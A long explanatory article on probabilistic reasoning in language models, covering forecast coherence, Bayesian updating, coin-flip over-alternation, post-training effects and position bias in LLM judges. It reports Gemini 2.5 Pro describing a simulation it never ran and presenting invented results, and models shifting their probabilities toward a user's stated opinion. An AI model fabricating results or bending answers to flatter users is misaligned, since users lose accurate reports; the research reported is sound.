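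Each model also answered the same question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near .5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. People's repeated judgements vary in the same way.

A theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler predicts both results. In this theory, a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event occurs in them, and combines the count with a prior expectation centred on one half. The strength of this expectation is β. If θ is the probability of the event in the person's mental model of the world, the average judgement is

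N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this comes to .8θ + .1, so a probability of .05 becomes .14 and one of .9 becomes .82. If the underlying probabilities are .3 for A, .2 for B but not A, and .5 for A or B, the judgements are .34, .26 and .50. The sum that should be zero is then .34 + .26 − .50 = .10. Each added term contributes an extra .1 and each subtracted term removes .1, so the error depends on how many terms of each kind there are. The inverted U appears because a count of imagined cases varies most when the event's probability is near .5.

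The resemblance between models and people is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people make random errors in counting, fits the models' answers about as well. They also point out that answering .5 to every question would produce similar deviations from zero. Part of the inverted U is unavoidable, since answers that average close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary.

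### Changing odds in the light of evidence

To be coherent, probabilities must also change according to Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this in base models from five families, the largest with about 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers calculated the probabilities from the models' predictions of text instead of asking the models to state them.

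For example, researchers measured how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare, before and after adding a sentence in which the speaker prefers reading social observers. They also measured how likely the model was to produce that sentence for a fan of each author. Adding the sentence should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by the ratio of its likelihood for an Austen fan to its likelihood for a Shakespeare fan.

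Larger models came closer to Bayes' rule. The correlation between actual and correct changes was .66 for a Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion parameters and .74 for one with 8 billion. Across all the models, this score correlated at .906 with the logarithm of model size. The best models still made about a quarter of their changes in the wrong direction.

All the models also changed their odds too little on average. In the larger Llama model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 2.9 (10^.457). People also adjusted too little in the classic poker-chip experiments, but the cause may be different. Imran and colleagues link the models' shortfall to evidence sentences that were improbable as text. Errors in measuring the likelihoods would also make the average change look too small.

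These models had no opportunity to reason. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared newer models with and without reasoning, using invented proteins so that no model could remember the answers. Each of the 40 games had eight proteins, and the prompt gave each protein's initial probability and the statistics of its properties. The model chose up to six experiments and, after each result, gave a new probability for every protein.

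Without reasoning, all five models strayed far from the correct probabilities. By the end, the average probability they gave to the true protein was over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal forecaster's. Reasoning almost eliminated the error in the three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal forecaster.

In a smaller example with four proteins, the correct probabilities after one measurement were 96.7% for one protein, 3.3% for another and almost zero for the other two. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 gave 64.3% and 35.7%, so it identified the right protein but was far too uncertain. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct probabilities.

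In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer, so the model has to approximate it, usually by simulating many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it described a simulation and reported invented results, much as it had cited an imaginary random number generator when asked for a random digit. The table shows its answers in one example.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
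|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 27% |

When told not to simulate, Gemini used rough approximations and gave both Luminase and Somatoplexin a probability of zero. No later experiment could correct this error, because Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability by the strength of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero.

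### Separate and shared conversations

Filbry and colleagues also tested forecasts of real events, such as elections and stock prices, against three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- A stricter version of an event can't be more probable than a looser one.
- Two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

The test used ten scenarios for each rule and three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and an older, non-reasoning version of Qwen. In independent calls, the models broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios, with few exceptions. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance when the question said "four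 figures" instead. It also gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September and an 88% chance of none.

A pull towards one half can't explain the Taiwan forecasts, because it raises a low probability by as much as it lowers the probability of the opposite outcome. In the Bayesian Sampler example above, 20% and 80% would become 26% and 74%, which still add up to 100%.

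When the models answered the related questions in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in only three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. Apparently the models could apply the rules once their earlier answers were in the prompt. But a shared conversation can hide a disagreement without resolving it. If Gemini had first given a blockade 35% and then subtracted from 100%, it would have given 65% for no blockade. If it had started with 88% for no blockade, it would have given 12% for a blockade. Both pairs add up to 100%, but a blockade is nearly three times as likely in the first.

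The failure rate in independent calls is high partly because the test counted any difference, however small, as a violation, and because a temperature of 0.7 makes answers vary even when the question is identical. Some of the pairs also weren't exactly equivalent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's forecasts of 70% for "block" and 60% for "strike down" are coherent, although the paper lists them as a violation.

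### What a trader could earn from the contradictions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed a measure that makes allowance for small differences. It treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a market and calculates the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by changing them. A trader who moves a price from f to p earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. For an event with forecast f and its opposite with forecast g, the largest guaranteed profit is

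−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

If f and g add up to 1, the expression in brackets is also 1 and the profit is zero. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, the profit is about .01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for a violation. Gemini's Taiwan forecasts guarantee a profit of .079, a serious violation by this standard. But Filbry and colleagues also list a pair that would pass. Gemini gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and anyone else 55%, which guarantees a profit of only .0025.

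Paleka and colleagues applied ten kinds of consistency check to models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3.1. Even o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of the pairs made up of a prediction-market question and its opposite.

The researchers then tested whether more coherent models were also more accurate. The best predictor of accuracy was a check on conditional probabilities, which requires that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). On questions from prediction markets, violations of this rule had a correlation of .92 with the Brier score, so models that broke it more also made worse forecasts. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was .71. The check on opposites predicted accuracy much less well, with correlations of .60 and −.36 on the same two sets of questions.

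The .92 correlation is the highest of 40 for individual checks, and the only one above .9, so luck probably contributed to it. But the eight correlations for the two checks that multiply conditional probabilities are all at least .69. These checks are also harder to pass by accident. A model that answers 50% to everything is perfectly coherent when asked about an event and its opposite, but it fails the conditional check because .5 × .5 is .25, not .5.

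Better models tend to be both more accurate and more coherent, so the two would be correlated even if coherence didn't help accuracy. For comparison, the researchers used errors on a general knowledge test, which correlated with the Brier score at only .55 and .38. Conditional coherence therefore predicted forecasting ability better than general knowledge did, at least in this small group of models.

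Making a forecaster more coherent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system around GPT-4o mini that generated related questions and adjusted the forecasts to remove any guaranteed profit from betting against them. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustments, but not reliably on other checks. Their accuracy, measured by Brier score, didn't reliably improve.

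### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues had more success by giving a second model the reasons behind each forecast. Their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, was initially badly incoherent. The sum of its probabilities for a question and its opposite differed from 100% by a root-mean-square average of about 22 percentage points.

For each question, another model wrote several related ones: its opposite, stricter and looser versions, and where possible a set of alternatives, exactly one of which must happen. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately and explained its forecast. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, then read all the forecasts and explanations in the group and produced new probabilities. The researchers had trained Qwen3.6 on earlier questions, with roughly equal penalties for inaccuracy, incoherence and departing from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

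On 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, this method lowered the Brier score from .152 to .138, a 9.3% improvement. The gap between a question and its opposite shrank from 22 points to 7. The table compares the method with several alternatives. Negative numbers are improvements, and the middle column covers all sets of forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Brier score | Totals that miss 100% | Stricter event more probable |
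|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for incoherence in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes forecasts coherent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The improvement in accuracy doesn't seem to come from coherence. Without the penalty for incoherence, the method was just as accurate but left far more contradictions. The explanations mattered much more for accuracy. Averaging ten forecasts also gave most of the improvement, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (p = .21). When GPT-5.1 reconciled the forecasts without special training, they became perfectly coherent but less accurate.

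Yuan and colleagues also tried moving every forecast away from 50%, for example from 70% to 81%. This should have helped if GPT-5.1's forecasts were strongly biased towards 50%, as the Bayesian Sampler suggests. But it made the Brier score 1.7% worse, so the Bayesian Sampler may not apply to newer models that search for evidence and reason about it.

### How incoherent forecasters can tie with professionals

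*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a tiny gap compared with how much the results varied between questions (p = .935). A year earlier, they had won by 20 points. The result doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, and four of the professionals did better than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

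Results on the ForecastBench test are similar but more contested. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the test's organisers announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, while the AI models keep improving. Both have a stake in the question, since de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and Good Judgment sells forecasts by people.

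De Neufville also writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. This is compatible with GPT-5.1's errors, because a model can follow the rule within one conversation and break it across several. A tournament usually wouldn't reveal this inconsistency, because it scores each forecast against the outcome. If the tournament doesn't also ask the opposite question, the incoherent answer a bot would have given doesn't affect its score.

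Averaging forecasts also makes them more consistent. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten forecasts for each question, the squared error in the sum of the probabilities for opposite outcomes fell by 76%, so most of this incoherence was random variation between calls. A team of ten bots probably benefits similarly.

Another reason is that forecasts are often worse for the opposite of a question than for the original. A coherent forecaster has the same Brier score on both, but GPT-5.1 scored .152 on the original questions and .176 on their opposites. Averaging each original forecast with 100% minus the forecast for the opposite question would make the two agree. This would reduce the mean of the two scores, .164, by a quarter of the average squared gap between the two values being averaged, which was .047. The resulting score, .164 − .012 = .152, is no better than that of the original forecasts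 alone, because averaging removes some random error but also brings in the worse forecasts.

### Where incoherence does harm

The same figures show that incoherence makes forecasts less accurate for anyone who happens to word a question the less favourable way. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 16% worse when the question asked whether something would *not* happen, although both wordings require the same knowledge.

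The problem is larger when a user wants to compare several outcomes, such as the chances of five candidates. For sets of three or more alternatives, GPT-5.1's totals missed 100% by a root-mean-square gap of about 47 percentage points. Averaging ten forecasts reduced the squared error by only 21%, so most of the error was systematic and asking again wouldn't fix it. A user could rescale the numbers to add up to 100%, but this assumes that every forecast is wrong by the same proportion.

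Incoherence costs money when a model trades at its own stated prices. At its prices for the Taiwan question, Gemini would pay $1.23 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $1, so it would lose 23 cents whatever happened. A trading system can avoid this certain loss by checking each new price against the contracts it already holds. The risk is greater if it quotes prices in independent calls and accepts every offer.

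A model can also mislead a user by shifting its probabilities towards the user's opinion. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that raises a probability from 70% to 95% only because the user expects the event. Some increase might be reasonable, since an opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* therefore compares the effect of the user's opinion with the effect of the same opinion from an unnamed third party. It also calculates what Bayes' rule requires, based on the model's own answers about how likely the evidence was.

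Models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. They changed their probabilities more in response to an opinion when it was the user's. In most models that already reacted too strongly to evidence, this significantly increased the error. In models that reacted too weakly, it sometimes reduced the error by coincidence. A forecasting tournament would not reveal this problem, because its questions don't include the opinion of the person asking.

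## Where do the errors come from?

Post-training causes much of the error in models' single random choices. Base models match the requested odds more closely than their post-trained versions do, although they already slightly favour some choices, such as 7. The source of over-alternation is less certain. Training text contains too few coin-flip series for models to be copying them, but models could have learned to over-alternate from what people write about randomness, or from the examples and ratings used in post-training.

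### Few coin flips in the training text

Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched samples of the kind of text used to train language models for series of ten or more Hs and Ts. They found two in a million documents from Dolma, a public training corpus, none in 500,000 documents from C4, another corpus, and at most two in 500,000 from Wikipedia. A statistics forum had more, but only 13 series in 115,000 documents, totaling 161 flips. Those flips had an alternation rate of .58, so the few examples they found do contain the human error.

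Shorter strings of H and T are easier to find, but most of them come from computer code. In six large corpora, H followed H 62% to 81% of the time, while H and T followed T about equally often. A model that copied these patterns would write too many runs of heads, but most tested models write too few.

The researchers also checked whether models repeat series they have memorised. They gave five models the first four or ten flips of a series that the same model had written earlier and asked for the rest. The new flips matched the old ones 46% to 54% of the time, about as often as expected by chance, and no continuation matched exactly. Llama 3 often starts with HTHH, which looks memorised, but the researchers couldn't find its source. Of 54 short series on the statistics forum, three began that way, about as many as expected by chance.

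These results rule out the copying of long H and T series as a general explanation, but they don't rule out much else. The searches didn't cover flips written out as words, strings of 0s and 1s, or lists of random digits. They also covered only samples, and at two series per million documents, a corpus of a billion documents would contain about 2,000 series.

The searches also don't rule out learning from prose. Sentences that describe random sequences as looking mixed could give a model that idea, even if it never saw an actual sequence. Van Koevering and Kleinberg conclude that the models must be generalising from a broader idea of binary randomness. That idea could easily be the human one, since people wrote most of the training text.

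Errors may also come from the examples that developers use in post-training, and a small number of these can have a visible effect. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of the name Elias and of lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Patients and missing spaces

The habit of alternating too often is not specific to coins, since it persisted in all eight descriptions that Van Koevering and Kleinberg tried. Alternation rates were highest, from .66 to .80, when the prompt asked the models to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control.

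Copied sequences can't be the reason here either, because the 1,679 two-valued sequences that the researchers extracted from forum posts about clinical topics had an average alternation rate of only .33. The researchers suspect that the models learned instead from descriptions of trial design, such as "every other patient".

This seems plausible, because real trials often use block randomisation to keep the groups balanced. Suppose a trial assigns patients in pairs, one to treatment and one to control, in random order. The assignment then always switches within a pair and switches half the time between pairs. For 20 patients, this gives an average of 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 switches out of 19, an alternation rate of .76. A model trained on descriptions of this practice could over-alternate without any misconception about chance, though it would still not be following a prompt that asked for random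 assignment with equal probability.

The effect of spacing is harder to explain as a belief about randomness. Leaving out the spaces between flips made the small Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models repeat too often, while GPT-4 still alternated 60% of the time. Spaces make each flip a separate token, but without them a single token can hold two flips, such as HH or HT, so the model can choose two flips at once.

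Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested whether tokens containing more than one flip matter by preventing Llama 3.1 from using them. Its alternation rate hardly changed (.62 before and .64 after), so they concluded that these tokens weren't responsible. But the model hadn't used any in that test even before the ban, so tokens that hold two flips may still explain the reversal in series without spaces.

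### Looking inside the model

A language model computes its scores in a series of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers called activations. Van Koevering and Kleinberg examined the activations of four small models using probes and the logit lens. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the model's next flip from one layer's activations. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

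Probes were right 63% to 89% of the time in the earliest layer, and hardly more often in later layers. The logit lens's accuracy was mostly at or below chance until the last quarter of the layers, then rose to between 66% and 89%. The researchers conclude that the network encodes the bias early and expresses it late.

A simpler reading of the early layers is that they contain only the latest flip. If a model alternates 69% of the time, a probe that learns to guess the opposite of the latest flip will be right 69% of the time, and a lens that reads out the latest flip unchanged will be right the other 31%. In the earliest layer of Gemma 2, the probe was right 69.1% of the time and the lens 30.9%. For each of the other three models, the two figures add up to between 102% and 108% rather than 100%, so this can't fully explain their results, but it probably explains a large part of them.

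The preference for switching affects the model's scores mainly in the last layers. Training on human text and post-training both change these layers, so the effect's location doesn't show how the model acquired the preference.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained versions gives more direct evidence. West and Potts tested the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions at each of two sizes. They repeatedly asked each version for a single whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. One of the four post-trained versions had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The other three had also been trained on comparisons or scores of different answers.

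The base model already chose 7 more often than any other number, but its choices were much more even than those of the post-trained versions, whose chi-square values were about ten times as high or more. Of the four post-trained versions, the one with only supervised fine-tuning chose most evenly, while Meta's own chose 7 most of the time. The larger models chose less evenly than the smaller ones, with or without post-training.

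The preference for 7 therefore existed in a weak form before post-training. The avoidance of repeats apparently arose during post-training, since only the post-trained versions showed it in the series of ten numbers described earlier.

Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit, with reasoning turned off in the post-trained models, and recorded the probability each model gave to each digit as its first token. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, in percent.

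| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| After post-training | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. Its base version gave no digit more than 13.5%, while the post-trained version gave one digit 66% and another 31%.

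The most detailed evidence comes from Jang and colleagues, who compared base and post-trained versions of three models on five target distributions. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. After post-training, the average error rose from 19% to 34% for Llama 3.1, from 20% to 45% for Mistral and from 20% to 54% for Qwen 2.5. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three did badly on two targets with five options. One clear exception to the trend was the 70/30 target, which Llama's post-trained version missed by two percentage points and its base model by 15.

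They then followed OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training:

- The base model had an average error of 24%.
- Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 32%.
- Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 41%.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they are correct, raised it to 44%.

Extra training of any kind might have had this effect, so Jang and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen 2.5 that was trained further on a huge amount of code and other text, but not on instructions. Its error was 17%, slightly lower than the original base model's 20%.

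In their last test, they calculated how fine-tuning had changed each of a model's parameters, then scaled that change up or down before adding it to the base model. The error grew with the size of the change. For OLMo 2, it was 24% with none of the change, 32% with all of it and 41% with 1.25 times the change. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning caused the narrowing.

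### Biases that depend on the base model

An experiment on other human biases seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data.

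Fine-tuning still made at least one bias much stronger. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions was at most .03 in both base models, but .53 and .39 in their original fine-tuned versions. The base model may largely determine which biases appear, while fine-tuning brings them out. Llama's preference for 7 fits this description well. However, OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so their different patterns of bias may not come entirely from the text.

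### Why training on good answers narrows choices

Post-training usually judges one answer at a time, and a single answer can't show whether a model followed the right odds. Suppose a user asks a model to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and a grader gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.9 because A seems slightly more fitting. If the model answers A with probability p, its average score is 0.9 + 0.1p. This is highest when p is 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. If the grader gave both answers the same score, the model still wouldn't score higher for keeping to 70/30.

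Human raters may add to the problem by preferring text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) tested this with 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned its text a higher probability. The weight of this preference, α, was .57 with one base model and .65 with another. Part of the preference may reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

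*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what such a preference does in a common form of post-training. The model tries to earn high scores while paying a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If the scores include α times the logarithm of an answer's base probability, the best solution is

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

When all the answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out. The exponent is greater than 1, so it exaggerates the base model's preferences, as a low temperature does. If α = .57 and, for illustration, β = .1, the exponent is 6.7. A base model that correctly answered A 70% of the time would then answer A 99.7% of the time. If it chose 7 with probability 15% and each of ten other numbers with probability 8.5%, the probability of 7 would rise to 82%.

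This fits Llama's 7 but not the OLMo table. OLMo's base model gave 4 a slightly higher probability than 3, and raising both probabilities to the same power can't reverse their order. Yet the post-trained model was 16 times as likely to choose 3. Something in its post-training must have favoured 3 specifically, perhaps the example answers.

Raters' preferences also can't explain why Mistral's error more than doubled, because its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning might strengthen a model's favourite answers even without raters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) suggests that even random rewards go disproportionately to a model's most likely answers, because the model produces them more often. But *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that some reported cases of narrowing could be artefacts of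 numerical precision.

The choice of training examples also affects how varied a model's answers are. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked versions of OLMo 3 through post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, such as summaries, maths problems and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. A version that learned from the reasoning of two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning. Another version continued from that model with supervised fine-tuning on examples from a wider range of sources, which reduced the loss to 38%. After the remaining stages, both versions had only a little over a third of the base model's variety left.

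Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. Reinforcement learning could still be a cause, because these versions had hardly improved and the training may have changed them less. On one set of school maths problems, they answered 49% to 61% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the version trained on reasoning. These figures may not carry over to coins and digits, because none of the 15 tasks asked for a random choice, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models give answers that are too varied.

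### A bias that post-training weakens

Post-training doesn't strengthen every bias. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

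When asked to answer immediately, three larger Llama and Qwen models cooperated in every one of 50 rounds, while the smallest, Llama 3 8B, nearly always defected. The logit lens showed that this small model also had a tendency to cooperate. Defection was more likely in its first 24 layers, then the probability of cooperating rose to 95% near the end, and the last of its 32 layers reduced it to 39%. In the base version, the probability reached about 99%, with no such drop afterwards. Post-training had therefore restrained a tendency the model already had. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that this tendency came from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, though they didn't test this.

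When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation rates fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. The payoffs hadn't changed, so the drop came from the wording, which is a form of token bias.

It doesn't explain why models fail to randomise. The researchers found a pattern in the small model's activations that they could adjust to make it go from always defecting to cooperating more than 90% of the time. Adjusting the same pattern had no reliable effect in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium is to choose heads or tails at random with equal odds. The larger models chose heads and tails almost equally often, but they did so by alternating. At temperature 0, two copies of the same model could alternate in step, so one won all 50 rounds.

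### Which source explains which error

The software draws tokens in the same way before and after post-training, so the way models produce tokens can't explain why post-training makes their choices less random. It does explain why small changes in format matter so much. Gu and colleagues point out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so a model that should choose between them at random has to put the right odds on the second token. Most training never requires a model to match stated odds, but *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that training on whole distributions greatly reduced the error, even for six kinds of distribution that weren't in the training data.

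Post-training is the best explanation for models that almost always choose the more likely option, since people tend to choose each option in proportion to its probability. The most likely explanation for favourite numbers is that human text gives the base model a weak preference and post-training exaggerates it. But this explains the preference for 7 better than it explains OLMo's preference for 3 or the various favourites of other models.

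Errors in reasoning about probability probably come more from the original training text than from post-training. Imran and colleagues tested base models, which have had no post-training, and found that they changed their odds too little in response to evidence. The wrong advice to switch doors in the golden sheep problem probably also comes from human text, but from text that corrects a mistake.

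Over-alternation is the hardest error to trace to a source. West and Potts's results suggest that it appears during post-training, at least for digits, but it could still come from people. Someone who thinks that H T H T T H looks more random than H H H H T H may write the first as an example answer or rate it higher. A model could then learn the misconception from these examples and ratings, even if it hadn't learned it from the pretraining text. The base model's more realistic repeats might come from the output of random number generators, which programmers often post online.

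Van Koevering and Kleinberg didn't compare models before and after post-training, so their coin flips can't settle the question. OLMo would suit this comparison because its developers have released its intermediate versions and training data. Researchers could measure its alternation rate after each stage, then search the training examples from the stage where the rate rises.

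## What goes wrong when models judge answers or simulate random samples?

When a model has no good reason to prefer one option, it tends to show a fixed preference instead of choosing at random. It may favour whichever of two equally good answers comes first, or give nearly the same answer a hundred times when simulating a hundred survey respondents. Developers and researchers often add up thousands of such outputs, but this doesn't cancel out a fixed preference.

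### Swapping the order of two answers

Developers often use one model to judge other models' answers because human raters are slow and expensive. The order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality, so researchers check a judge by showing it each pair in both orders. If the judge picks the first answer both times, or the second both times, it has changed which answer it prefers.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran this check on 16 judges with reasoning switched off. The median judge flipped on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers, and on 17% from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The rates were higher for answers that were nearly the same. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries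 of the same newspaper article, all about a tenth of its length, and flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs.

A fair coin would settle near-ties like these better than a biased judge. Suppose a company compares chatbots A and B on 1,000 questions and always lists A's answer first. On 600 questions one answer is clearly better, and each chatbot wins 300. The other 400 are near-ties. If the judge tossed a fair coin for these, each chatbot would win about 200 of them, give or take 10, and the totals would be roughly equal. A judge that always picked the first answer in a near-tie would give all 400 to A, which would win by 700 to 300. Showing each pair in both orders removes this advantage, because each near-tie then counts once for A and once for B.

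A high flip rate doesn't by itself prove that a judge favours one position, because a judge that tossed a coin on every call would also flip on half of the pairs. It would choose whichever answer came first both times on a quarter of them, and whichever came second both times on another quarter. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 53% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, close to the coin's rate. But it chose whichever summary came first both times on about 52% of pairs, and whichever came second both times on only 1%. A flip rate far above 50% is also a sign of bias. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the small Llama 3 model was inconsistent on 76% of pairs.

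The favoured position can change with the layout of the prompt. Most of Zarei and colleagues' judges preferred the summary next to the article, so they favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them. GPT-4o-mini preferred the second summary in both layouts. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for 21 of 29 questions, the same model usually preferred the first answer. Developers therefore can't measure a judge's position preference once and apply the same correction in every setting.

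Zarei and colleagues think judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. Their data support this only weakly, since the pairs on which judges flipped were hardly more similar than the rest. But all the pairs were very similar, so there may have been too little variation to reveal a difference. Norman and colleagues' results fit the explanation better. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% to 38% on the harder test. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell, but both picked the correct answer over 95% of the time on that test, which means few of its pairs were near-ties for them.

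Letting a judge declare a tie also helps. When Zarei and colleagues added this option and had the judges compare the summaries on separate criteria, inconsistent verdicts fell by 44% to 65%.

Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal its bias toward one position. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of .992 out of 1 when Norman and colleagues repeated their questions, but it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. A fair coin would give inconsistent answers on any one pair but favor neither position over many pairs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested models as essay graders, found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate.

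### Favourite scores

Many judges score each answer on its own instead of comparing two answers, and models favour certain scores just as they favour certain random numbers. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge that favoured a score of 4. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models avoided both ends of the scale. Scores also depend on the numbers used on the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only these numbers and converted the results to a common scale, where 14% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on an ordinary five-point scale.

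Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested whether favourite scores and favourite random numbers are connected. They asked five small open-weight models for random numbers within the range of a scoring scale, then used the results to correct the models' scores:

corrected probability ∝ original probability × (fair share / share when asked for a random number)^λ

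The exponent λ sets the strength of the correction. On a scale from 0 to 5, a uniform random choice would pick each number one sixth of the time. If a model picks 4 half the time when asked for a random number, and λ is 1, the correction divides the probability of scoring an answer 4 by three. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

When the models rated how similar two sentences were, this correction raised the average correlation with human ratings from .62 to .65, or to .72 when the request for a random number also described the rating task. Most of that gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved from .07 to .47, while Qwen 2.5 and Mistral hardly changed. The correction did little for ratings of how helpful a chatbot's answer was. An older method, which finds a model's favourite scores by having it rate an empty input, worked about as well overall. In some small models,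 a preference for certain numbers does seem to carry over from random choices to scores, but asking for random numbers isn't a uniquely good way to measure it.

### The previous case

People who decide many cases in a row tend to decide each one the opposite way from the last. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found this among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and the merits of the cases didn't explain it. An asylum judge who has just approved several applications may feel that the next is unlikely to deserve approval, even though the cases are unrelated. Such switches were more common after longer streaks, among less experienced decision-makers, and when people had less incentive to be accurate. Chen and colleagues couldn't entirely rule out a contrast effect, in which an average case looks weak because it follows a strong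 one.

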